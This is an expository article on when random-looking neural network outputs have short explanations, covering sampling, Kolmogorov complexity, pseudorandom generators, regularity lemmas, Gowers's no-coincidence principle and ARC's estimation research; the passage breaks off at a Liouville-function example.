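# Structure and randomness in neural network behaviour: when random-looking outputs have a short explanation

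## What it means for a computation's outputs to be structured, random or explained

The study of structure and randomness in neural network behaviour spans machine learning and theoretical computer science. Its central question is how much of a large computation's behaviour a short argument can explain.

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training consists of adjusting the weights. Once it stops, the weights stay put, and the network is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense: the same input always produces the same output. (Chatbots vary their replies because the surrounding software picks each word at random from a list of probabilities. The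 probabilities themselves come from a fixed function.)

The simplest case is a network that takes n bits and returns a single bit. A list of all 2ⁿ possible inputs in order, with the network's output next to each, is called an *output table*, and it is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Some tables are easy to explain. For example, if the network returns 1 exactly when more than half of its input bits are 1, that rule determines every entry. Other tables look like a record of coin flips even though no random process produced them, and researchers disagree about these tables.

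Most questions about behaviour also depend on the *input distribution*, which gives the probability of each input. Suppose a network with 30 input bits returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If every input is equally likely, its average output is just under one in a billion. If that one input makes up half of all requests, the same network's average output is one half.

The average of a fixed network's output over the input distribution is its *expected output*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call this the "quenched" average, a term from statistical physics, because the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the most basic kind of neural network. Much of the older theory of deep learning deals with the "annealed" average, which is taken over many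 possible choices of weights. It describes a typical network and may be far from the expected output of a particular one.

### Sampling and what it costs

With 30 input bits, a computer can fill in the whole table of outputs, which has about 1.07 billion entries. Each additional input bit doubles the work. At 100 bits the table has about 10³⁰ entries, too many for anyone ever to fill in, and real networks take far more than 100 bits.

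The usual solution is sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, in which we draw N inputs at random from the input distribution, run the network on each, and average the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by N. (The sum of N independent draws has N times the variance of one draw, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N².) This formula does not depend on the size of the table. For an output that is 1 with frequency p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of at most 0.005 whether the table has a thousand entries or 10³⁰.

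Sampling gives a good estimate of a computation's average output for little computation, so it is the standard against which other methods are judged. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation to which Wu and colleagues belong, has built its research programme around developing methods that can compete with sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits for which a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, while the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to reveal the discrepancy, but they don't show what causes it.

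Sampling has two weaknesses as a way to estimate numbers. First, the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, N, so one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many runs. Second, rare events need even more runs. If an event has a small probability p, the typical error is about √(p/N), which is larger than p until N exceeds 1/p. With fewer runs than that, the event will probably never appear in the sample. Estimating p to within ten per cent takes about 100/p runs.

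ARC illustrates how knowledge of the computation could reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a catastrophic output occurs exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling outputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take roughly three million. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the product is too low by a factor of a trillion.

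### Entropy and the shortest program

One measure of how much pattern a table contains is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An outcome with probability P has log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, so one can compress a long record of its tosses to a little under half its length.

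Entropy is defined for probability distributions, not for a single object such as a finished output table. We can still pick an input at random and compute the entropy of the output bit, but the result depends only on the fraction of ones in the table. The entropy is 1 bit both for a table that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and for a table of fair coin flips with equally many zeros and ones, so it does not distinguish the regular table from the random one.

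*Kolmogorov complexity* applies to single objects. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, with no limit on how long the program runs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard examples. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first n bits of pi also have very low complexity, because a program of fixed length can compute them given n, which takes about log n bits to specify. No string needs a program much longer than itself, because a program can always contain the string and print it.

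Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a compiler of fixed length can translate any program from one language to the other. This constant can be large, so the theory is more informative about long strings than about short ones. Kolmogorov complexity is also consistent with entropy. If someone tosses a biased coin n times, the complexity of the resulting string is, with probability close to 1, about n times the entropy of a single toss.

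Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than a 2⁻ᶜ share of all n-bit strings can be shortened by more than c bits. Whatever the length of the strings, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for savings of c bits *or* more when programs mark their own end, which is the version of the definition most theorists prefer.

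This *counting argument* implies that chance is not a believable source for a million-bit string that has a 900,000-bit program. But failing to find a short program does not show that a string is random, because K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. Each shorter program found gives a tighter upper bound on K, but there is in general no way to tell whether an even shorter one exists. A file that the compressor gzip cannot shrink may still have a very short program.

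### Random-looking output from a short rule

Pi is the obvious example of such a string. Sudan (2011) opens *Patterns hidden from simple algorithms* by asking whether the number 9021960864034418159813 is random. The number is a stretch of pi starting at the 714th decimal place, but it looks random to a reader who does not know that.

Considerable evidence suggests that the digits of pi continue to look random. Mathematicians call a number *normal* in base 10 if every block of k digits appears with long-run frequency 10⁻ᵏ, as it would in a sequence of random digits. *Digits of pi* (2025) collects the earlier tests. Trueb counted all blocks of up to three digits in the first 22.4 trillion decimal digits and found frequencies consistent with normality, and Plouffe searched the first trillion digits for patterns and found none.

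The largest test so far puts the digits to work. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, took 314 trillion digits of pi and used them in place of random numbers in a sampling calculation. Consecutive blocks of digits served as the coordinates of points in a unit square. The share of random points that land inside a quarter circle of radius 1 should be π/4, so four times the observed share is an estimate of pi. From about 22.4 trillion points they obtained 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The true value is 3.14159265. The miss is 1.4 standard errors, which is the sort of miss that truly random points often produce, and the standard error is what the variance-over-N formula predicts. (As a way of computing pi this is absurd, with 314 trillion digits going in and seven coming out. It does show how slowly sampling converges.)

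None of this proves that pi is normal, and nobody had proved it when Razeto and Rossi wrote in August 2026. Goldreich (2008) also warns in *Pseudorandom Generators* that a number generator may pass some list of statistical tests and still fail the next one. Theorists therefore replaced the list with a whole class of tests.

In their definition, a *generator* is an efficient deterministic program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string. A *distinguisher* is any efficient program that takes a string and returns 0 or 1. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The generator is *pseudorandom* if no distinguisher can distinguish its output from coin flips. More exactly, for every distinguisher and every polynomial p, the probability that the distinguisher returns 1 on the generator's output must differ by less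 than 1/p(k) from the probability that it returns 1 on a truly random string of the same length, once k is large enough.

Pi does badly by this definition. Sudan imagines a source that picks a random starting place among the first 10,000 digits of pi and outputs the next 20. A program that stores those 10,000-odd digits can identify every output of the source. The chance that it will wrongly identify a truly random string as a piece of pi is at most 1 in 10¹⁶, because at most 10⁴ of the 10²⁰ possible strings are on its list. So the digits of pi look random to testers that count blocks of digits, but not to a tester that computes pi. The evidence that they look random even to weak classes of tester is experimental, because a proof would have to show that no algorithm in the class can find a pattern, and such proofs are among the hardest in computer science.

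Unlike pi, a real pseudorandom generator has a secret seed, which the tester cannot work out from the output. This requires a computation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. A *one-way function* is a function f that an efficient program can compute but no efficient program can invert on typical outputs. Given f(x) for a random x, an efficient program's chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value is smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, once the input length n is large enough. Lecture notes from Stanford list variants of factoring and of modular exponentiation as plausible candidates. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product appears to be very hard for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

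Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and one direction is simple to prove. Take a generator that stretches k bits to 2k. It has at most 2ᵏ outputs among the 2²ᵏ strings of length 2k, so a random string of that length is almost never an output. Anyone who could efficiently run the generator backwards could then test a string by looking for its seed. If they found one, the string almost certainly came from the generator. A generator whose outputs pass all efficient tests for randomness must therefore be hard to run backwards, which makes it a one-way function. The other direction, building a generator from an arbitrary one-way function, is much harder to prove.

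A neural network can implement any logic circuit of roughly its own size, and cryptographers know how to turn a pseudorandom generator into a small circuit containing a secret key. So if one-way functions exist, there are networks of moderate size whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips, provided the test can only choose inputs and observe outputs.

### Describing a table and explaining it

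The output table of the network with 30 input bits and one output bit is a string of 2³⁰ bits, about 1.07 billion. If the network has 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, the weights take up 160,000 bits. A program containing these weights and a few lines of code to run the network on every input in turn can print the entire table. The Kolmogorov complexity of the table is therefore at most slightly over 160,000 bits, less than a six-thousandth of the table's length.

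By the counting argument, this is a large amount of compression, because networks of this size can produce at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ different tables, a tiny fraction of those that coin flips could produce. The calculation doesn't depend on what the network does, so it applies equally to a trained network, a network whose weights were set by coin flips, and the network with the secret key. Every such table is compressible in Kolmogorov's sense because the network is itself a short description of the table.

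So if "has a compact explanation" meant "has a short program", every network would be explained the moment someone wrote down its weights, and there would be nothing to argue about. The measure misleads in the other direction too. A string of real coin flips has nearly the highest complexity possible, yet, as ARC puts it, one sentence tells everything important about it: "it's random". (Theorists have proposed *sophistication*, the length of only the structural part of a string's shortest description, to deal with this.)

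To add something to the bare weights, an explanation should let us answer questions about the table, such as what the average output is or how often a rare event occurs, with less computation than we would need to get equally good answers by running the network. In another example from ARC, a circuit takes 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. The reasons the other ninety have no effect may be complicated, but someone who knows that they have none needs just 1,024 runs, one for each setting of the first ten bits, to get the exact average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. If that average is 0.49, estimating it from 1,024 random inputs gives a typical error of about 0.016, which is too large to tell 0.49 from 0.5.

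The exact value of the average in this example, 0.49, remains unexplained. The number of heads in 1,024 fair coin flips typically differs from 512 by about 16, and 49 per cent is only ten short, so this gap needs no explanation. ARC calls it part of the circuit's "unexplainable randomness". If all 2¹⁰⁰ entries had been separate coin flips, the average would have differed from one half by less than a trillionth, and a gap of 0.01 would have been virtually impossible. Such a large gap was possible because ninety of the bits are irrelevant to the output.

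An explanation could just state that "the average is 0.49", which gives the right number but explains nothing. To prevent this, ARC requires an explanation to be useful for computing many averages. ARC splits the input into a context and a remainder, then asks for the average output over all remainders for a randomly chosen context. A 50-bit context gives about 10¹⁵ such averages. The explanation can't list them all, because it may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own length, so it has to contain something from which an algorithm can work them out.

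The explanation ARC has in mind is a text in a formal language, meant for an algorithm to use. It may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to humans, and it is compact only in comparison with the output table. Evidence that such explanations exist would therefore not show that networks also have explanations people could read and understand.

There is at least one setting where a method can beat sampling. For wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, Wu and colleagues estimate the expected output from the weights alone, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method outperforms sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grows for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes comes within 30 per cent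 of the true probability for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect with the same compute. These networks are untrained, so the result does not show whether sampling can also be beaten on trained networks.

How far such explanations reach is where opinion divides, and a person can hold parts of more than one of the following views.

The first is that every improbable regularity has a reason. If a network's outputs differ from a sensible rough estimate by more than chance allows, some structural fact explains the difference. ARC has adopted this idea, which goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle".

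A different view is that structure depends on the observer's computing power, so the same table can be orderly to an observer with enough time and random to one without. Goldreich states this view for randomness in general, and Finzi and colleagues develop it for machine learning with a measure they call epiplexity.

The most pessimistic view is that some behaviour has no compact explanation, so for certain questions about certain networks, no method does substantially better than running the network and counting the outcomes.

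## How mathematicians split an object into a structured part and a random-looking part

An output table may be partly regular and partly random-looking. Mathematicians meet the same mixture in sets of whole numbers and in large graphs. Their general method is to split the object into a simple part and a remainder that behaves like noise, then deal with the two separately. Tao (2007) surveys this method in *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*.

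Tao's main example is a theorem about arithmetic progressions, which are sequences of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, even one in a thousand, contains progressions of every finite length.

The difficulty is that we know only the set's density. Suppose first that each number belongs to the set at random with probability δ. A given progression of length k then lies in the set with probability δᵏ, and there are infinitely many progressions. Suppose instead that the set consists of all n for which the fractional part of n√2 is at most 0.1. Since 985√2 is about 1393.00036, adding 985 to n changes the fractional part by only about 0.00036, so the first 279 terms of the progression 0, 985, 1970, ... are all in the set. Both sets contain long progressions, but for unrelated reasons. If a third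 set is a random selection from the second, we need both reasons to prove that it contains long progressions.

The proofs that Tao describes all rely on a theorem that splits an arbitrary set into these ingredients. To get such a theorem, one first chooses a class of structured objects, then proves a dichotomy: any object that does not look random *correlates* with something in the class, meaning that the average of their product is noticeably different from zero. One records that piece of structure, looks at what remains, and repeats. The process has to stop, because a bounded object can only contain a bounded amount of such correlation. At the end there is a structured part of low complexity and a remainder that correlates with nothing in the class. (Tao calls the remainder pseudorandom even if no short rule produced it, which is a looser use of the word than in cryptography.)

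The split is useful when the remainder hardly affects the quantity one wants. For three-term progressions, Tao shows that a remainder with no correlation to any simple wave changes the count very little, so one can count progressions in the structured part alone. Often the basic split is too crude for this, because the error from the remainder is too large compared with what one knows about the structured part. Stronger versions add a third part, a small error, so that the remainder can look as random as one likes relative to the complexity of the structured part.

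### Graphs and prime numbers

The best-known theorem of this kind is Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which is about graphs (points with edges joining some of the pairs). For example, a million people might be divided into two camps, where two people know each other with probability 0.9 if they are in the same camp and 0.1 if they are not. The camps and the two probabilities are the structured part, and exactly who knows whom is the random-looking part.

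By the lemma, every large graph is roughly like this, though it may need more than two groups. A pair of groups A and B is called ε-regular if the density of edges between any part of A and any part of B is within ε of the density between A and B as a whole, provided each part contains at least a fraction ε of its group. For any ε > 0, there is a number M such that we can divide the points of any graph, whatever its size, into at most M groups, with the irregular pairs of groups accounting for at most a fraction ε of all pairs of points.

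*A unified abstract regularity lemma* (Carenini and Franchi, 2026) gives a short proof that covers this lemma and several relatives. The proof assigns each division into groups an *energy*, the average of the squared densities between groups, which lies between 0 and 1. If a division is not regular, the densities between some parts of the groups differ too much from the densities between the whole groups. Cutting the groups along those parts raises the energy by more than ε², where ε is the allowed average irregularity over all pairs of groups. The energy cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most about 1/ε² rounds of cutting.

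The number of groups can grow very quickly, because one round can turn m groups into m × 4ᵐ. Starting from a single group, the bound is 4 after one round, 1,024 after two, and a 620-digit number after three. With ε = 0.1, there can be a hundred rounds. The complexity of the structured part is therefore bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful for most graphs that arise in practice.

The same happens in the version for functions of n bits, which is closer to networks. Every such function has a set of input bits, of size bounded independently of n, such that for nearly all settings of those bits, fixing any r further bits changes the average output by at most ε. ARC's circuit in which only ten of 100 input bits matter is an easy case, because fixing those ten makes the output constant. In general, a round of the proof can enlarge a set of t bits to t + r × 2ᵗ bits. With r = 2, the bound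 on the set's size grows from 0 to 2, then 10, then 2,058. By the third round the bound is useless for a circuit with 100 input bits, since the set of all 100 bits always meets the condition.

The most famous use of the method is Ben Green and Terence Tao's proof that the prime numbers contain arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Szemerédi's theorem does not apply directly because the primes thin out. Near a large number N, only about one number in ln N is prime. Green and Tao got around this with what is now called a dense model theorem. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2008) summarise it in *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets*: if R is a random-looking set and D makes up a fixed share of R, then there is a set M that makes up a fixed share of *all* the numbers and that the tests cannot distinguish from D. Here D is the primes, adjusted for obvious patterns such as almost all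 of them being odd, and R is a set of "almost primes" that number theorists understand much better. Szemerédi's theorem shows that M contains progressions, and because counting progressions does not distinguish M from D, the primes must contain them too.

### A version for functions

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a version for arbitrary functions, with far better bounds. Let g be any function on a finite set of inputs with values between −1 and 1. (For a network with one output bit, write −1 in place of 0.) Let F be any class of tests, each of them also a function with values between −1 and 1. Then for every ε > 0 there is an approximation h, built from at most about 1/ε² of the tests, such that for every test f in F

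|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the input distribution. In other words, no test in F has a correlation of more than ε with the remainder g − h.

The proof is a procedure for building h. For convenience, assume that whenever f is in F, so is −f.

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Look for a test f in F whose correlation with g − h is more than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise replace h by h + εf and go back to step 2.

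To see why it stops, follow the average squared error E[(g − h)²]. After step 3 it becomes

E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2ε E[f(g − h)] + ε² E[f²].

The correlation E[f(g − h)] is more than ε, so the middle term subtracts more than 2ε². The last term adds at most ε², because f lies between −1 and 1. Each step therefore lowers the squared error by more than ε². The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot be negative, so there are at most 1/ε² steps. With ε = 0.1, each step lowers the error by more than 0.01, and the procedure ends within 100 steps.

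A sum of 100 tests, each multiplied by 0.1, may reach 10, although g never exceeds 1. Trevisan and colleagues therefore cut h off at 1 and −1 after every step. Cutting can undo part of a step, so they add a term to the squared error that tracks the amount cut off. The new total also starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least ε² each time, so the same limit on the number of steps holds. There is little room to lower this limit. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) cites a proof that any construction that uses the tests only as black boxes must call them some multiple of 1/ε² times.

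If the constant function 1 is among the tests, the average of h is within ε of the average of g, but h need not predict individual outputs. For example, suppose g is a table of coin flips, written as 1 and −1. Unless F is extremely large, every test in it will almost certainly have a correlation close to zero with g, so the procedure stops before its first step, leaving h = 0. This h is close to the average of g but differs from g by 1 on every input.

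Rare events are also a problem, because ε is an absolute error. Suppose a network returns 1 on one input in a billion and 0 on the rest. Then h = 0 passes every test at ε = 0.1, and the event only has to affect h once ε is below one in a billion, where the theorem allows 10¹⁸ tests. The same problem arises with ARC's requirement that an explanation give the average output in each of about 10¹⁵ contexts. A single context is such a small share of the inputs that h could be completely wrong there and still pass.

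The theorem also gives no practical way to find the tests, since its proof uses only the fact that they exist. If F is the class of all circuits up to some size, it contains far too many to try. For the network with a secret key, no efficient method given only inputs and outputs can succeed once F includes circuits as large as the network. Any h that passed would correlate strongly with the network's outputs, and this correlation would distinguish the outputs from coin flips.

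The theorem may tell someone who has the weights nothing new, because a network small enough to belong to F, the class of tests, can serve as its own approximation. When the tests are circuits of size s, the approximation has size about s/ε². With ε = 0.1, that is about a hundred times the size of a test, so the theorem guarantees an approximation smaller than the network only when the tests are less than about a hundredth of the network's size.

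### Forecasts, simulators and algorithms

Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the same condition separately. Suppose a bank predicts each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. If 70 per cent of some group repay, the predictions for that group should average 0.7. A predictor that does this for every group on a list is *multiaccurate*. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that multiaccuracy is exactly the 2009 condition on h, with the groups as tests. *Multicalibration* is stricter. It requires that, within each group, about 70 per cent of the people who received a prediction of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other predicted value.

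Casacuberta and colleagues show that a multiaccurate predictor h can pass every test in the class and still be a poor guide to g. They construct cases in which some test in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the true outcomes, yet no transformation of h's predictions has any correlation with them. If h is also calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group, then rounding its predictions to yes or no does at least as well as the best test in the class.

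Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, extend the theorem to functions with many possible outputs. Their h is a *simulator*, which is a randomised function. The tests cannot distinguish its outputs from those of g, even when the tests also receive the probabilities from which the simulator draws. The simulator's size grows polynomially with the number of possible outputs. Hu and Vadhan prove that full multicalibration requires the size to grow exponentially.

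A more surprising extension gives a simulator that passes tests much larger than itself. In the 2009 theorem, the simulator is larger than the tests it passes, and Trevisan and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable if the size is fixed in advance. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, avoid it by letting the size depend on g. For every g with n input bits, there is some size s at which a simulator no larger than s passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with ε = 0.1. Their construction allows larger tests each time h grows. Each test that still distinguishes h from g is used to lower the squared error by a fixed amount, so eventually none of the larger tests can distinguish them.

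However, s may have to be as large as n to the power 10³⁰⁰. A circuit of roughly 10³⁰ gates can store the entire output table of a function with 100 input bits, so for a network of any realistic size, the theorem allows a "simulator" that is just a copy of the network.

Dwork and Tankala use the result to describe what a test can detect from a few random samples. If a small circuit can test for a property of a function from a fixed number of random inputs and their outputs, then the property is close to one that depends only on the function's averages over a fixed number of pieces of the input space. A small circuit can also determine which piece an input belongs to.

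Green proved a regularity lemma for subsets of finite abelian groups, which are number systems where addition works much like adding hours on a clock. His proof shows only that a suitable division exists. *Constructive Arithmetic Regularity for Abelian Groups* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds one by checking whether particular elements belong to the set. The number of checks depends on the accuracy and on a property of the group called its exponent, but not on the group's size.

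### Random only to the chosen tests

All of these theorems take the class of tests, F, as given, and what counts as structured or random depends on that class. One example is a function of 100 input bits that returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of 50 are ones, and −1 otherwise. This function is called the *parity* of the subset. All inputs are equally likely, and F contains every test that reads at most 20 bits.

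Every test leaves at least 30 of the chosen bits unread. Flipping one of these changes the sign of the function's output but not the test's value. The 2¹⁰⁰ inputs therefore form pairs whose contributions cancel, so the correlation is exactly zero. The procedure stops immediately with h = 0, and the whole function is assigned to the random-looking part. Yet 100 bits describe the function completely, each recording whether a given input bit belongs to the subset.

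If F also includes the parity of every possible subset, one of its tests is g itself, and the rest have no correlation with g. At ε = 0.1 the procedure adds a tenth of g nine times and stops at h = 0.9g, with a squared error of 0.01. With the larger F, the same function counts as almost pure structure instead of pure noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, too many to try in turn, but the subset can be found by solving linear equations. Each observed output gives one equation in 100 unknowns, and slightly more than 100 random inputs are usually enough.

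Tao gives an example in which the choice of tests affects the answer. Take a large prime N, and map each number x from 0 to N − 1 to the point x²/N of the way round a circle, ignoring full turns. The linear tests are the functions that go round the circle at a constant speed. For N around a million, their correlations with this function are only about 0.001, so it looks random under all of them, even though it has a one-line formula. A random-looking part like this hardly affects counts of three-term progressions, but it can affect counts of four-term progressions as much as any function could, because when four numbers are evenly spaced, the squares of the first three determine the square of the fourth exactly. Counting four-term progressions therefore requires quadratic tests too.

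Tao remarks in a footnote that there is "considerable flexibility in where to draw the line". If F contains every function, all of g is structured, and if F contains only constants, the structured part of g is just its average. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a partly trained network's weights as a structured component plus a random one, which would require a similar choice.

Even when F is very broad, the remainder can have a short explanation that lies outside F, because the theorem guarantees only that no test in F correlates with the remainder by more than ε. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when F contains all circuits up to a given size s, provided s is at least the number of input bits. They pick g at random from a family of hash functions, which are simple formulas designed to scramble their inputs. With high probability, no circuit of size s correlates with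 g by more than 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the structured part is then zero and the random-looking part is all of g, even though a circuit only polynomially larger than s computes g exactly.

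## The view that every improbable regularity has a reason

A function can look random to every test in a large class and still have a short formula. Conversely, a pattern can be obvious and have no known explanation. On the first of the three views, an explanation still exists if the pattern is improbable enough.

Gowers gave this view its best-known form in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). One of his examples is the normality of π, the conjecture that every block of digits appears in π as often as it would among random digits. Mathematicians are extremely confident that π is normal, even though in 2023 nobody could rule out that all its digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s.

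Gowers argues that if π is not normal, there must be a reason for the bias. Almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up within the first million digits, and nobody has found one there.

He admits that the second step is the weaker one, because some patterns break only after a long time. For example,

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

To twelve decimal places, this number looks like a whole number. It comes so close because it is the sum of a series that starts with 640320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny. But this pattern lasts for a while and then stops. For π not to be normal, a pattern would have to *begin* after trillions of patternless digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for that.

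The first step applies his *no-coincidence principle*: whenever something happens in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. A convincing informal argument counts as a reason, even if it isn't a proof.

The principle also gives a meaning to the phrase "probably true". The digits of π are fixed, so π is either normal or not. Gowers interprets "π is almost certainly normal" to mean that there is almost certainly no reason for π to be biased, since mathematicians have never found such a reason for any comparable number.

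Gowers does not try to justify the principle and finds its success rather mysterious. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes the belief that every coincidence has a reason as unproved and unprovable, and says most mathematicians take it for granted.

### The presumption of independence

To call a mathematical fact improbable, we need a way to estimate its probability before we know whether it is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule mathematicians usually follow. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. We revise the estimate if someone points out a relation. The paper calls this the *presumption of independence* and credits Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it.

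The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over all x below 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs.

The two events are related, though. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by other small primes also affects the estimate. If the events were independent, a prime p would divide neither number with probability (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2 this is 1/4, but the true probability is 1/2, so we must multiply the estimate by 2. For p = 3 it is 4/9, but the true probability is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so we multiply by 3/4. For p = 5 the factor is 15/16, and the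 factors for larger primes approach 1. The product of all the factors is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 440,368. The actual number of twin prime pairs below 100 million is 440,312.

An estimate can also be completely wrong because the events are related. The only pair of primes that differ by 1 is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but the first calculation again gives about 333,500 such pairs.

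An estimate may also be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the corrected formula predicts 1.6 twin prime pairs, but there are four. Random events with that average would produce four or more about 7 per cent of the time, so no one needs to look for a reason.

Christiano and colleagues give a more instructive failure, using the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. If we treat sums of two cubes and single cubes as unrelated sets of numbers, we should expect about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in total. There are none up to a million. This would happen by chance with a probability of about 5 per cent, but there is a reason for it. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the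 estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

The same kind of estimate was right about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The presumption of independence predicts that this equation has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

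The rule also works for computations. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. Sampling could never settle whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros, but we can estimate the probability that one does. If we treat the values inside the calculation as independent, each input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one of them works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

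### How improbable is improbable enough

Improbable things happen constantly, so the principle needs a threshold. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The probability of getting those digits is one in a million, yet nobody finds them surprising. Gowers points out that 000000 would have been surprising because it is so easy to describe. He suggests that something counts as a "miracle" if it was very unlikely given what we expected and has a very simple description.

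Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, compares a coincidence's probability with the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose a possibility takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1 per cent of the time. Ten bits can specify 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to occur by chance, and finding one needs no explanation. In general, a coincidence that takes k bits to specify is outrageous only if its probability is far below 2⁻ᵏ.

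The number e^(π√163) passes this test easily. It lies within 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ of a whole number. The probability of being that close by chance is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², which is 39 bits of surprise. Choosing 163 from the first thousand whole numbers takes 10 bits, and the formula e^(π√n), which has about five symbols, might take another 15. The remaining 14 bits or so correspond to a chance of about one in 16,000. The run of six 9s within the first 800 digits of π is a weaker case. The chance that 800 random digits contain six equal digits in a row is a little under 1 per cent, and people would have noticed many other patterns too. Gowers calls this run genuinely surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

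Christiano and colleagues use the same reasoning to set a standard for estimation methods. Their standard concerns all statements whose estimated probability is below ε × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of the statement in bits. If the estimates are well calibrated, the expected number of true statements among them is at most ε, however many there are. If we find even one true statement when ε = 0.001, we have probably overlooked an argument that would have raised its estimated probability.

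The threshold allows some facts to have no reason. Suppose a number's binary digits are truly random. Of the 2ᵏ possible statements of its first k digits, exactly one is true, and no one could have identified it by argument. But that statement had probability 2⁻ᵏ and takes k bits to write, so it is not outrageous.

In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, the philosopher Marc Lange argues that several mathematical facts form a coincidence if no single explanation covers them together, even if each has its own explanation. He rejects the idea that a coincidence is just a surprising result. In Lange's terms, Gowers's principle is that nothing outrageously improbable is a coincidence. Gowers's own term "miracle", by contrast, applies to a result only until somebody explains it.

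### Estimating an average without sampling

In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC uses a function from number theory to contrast this kind of reasoning with sampling. The Liouville function λ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion.

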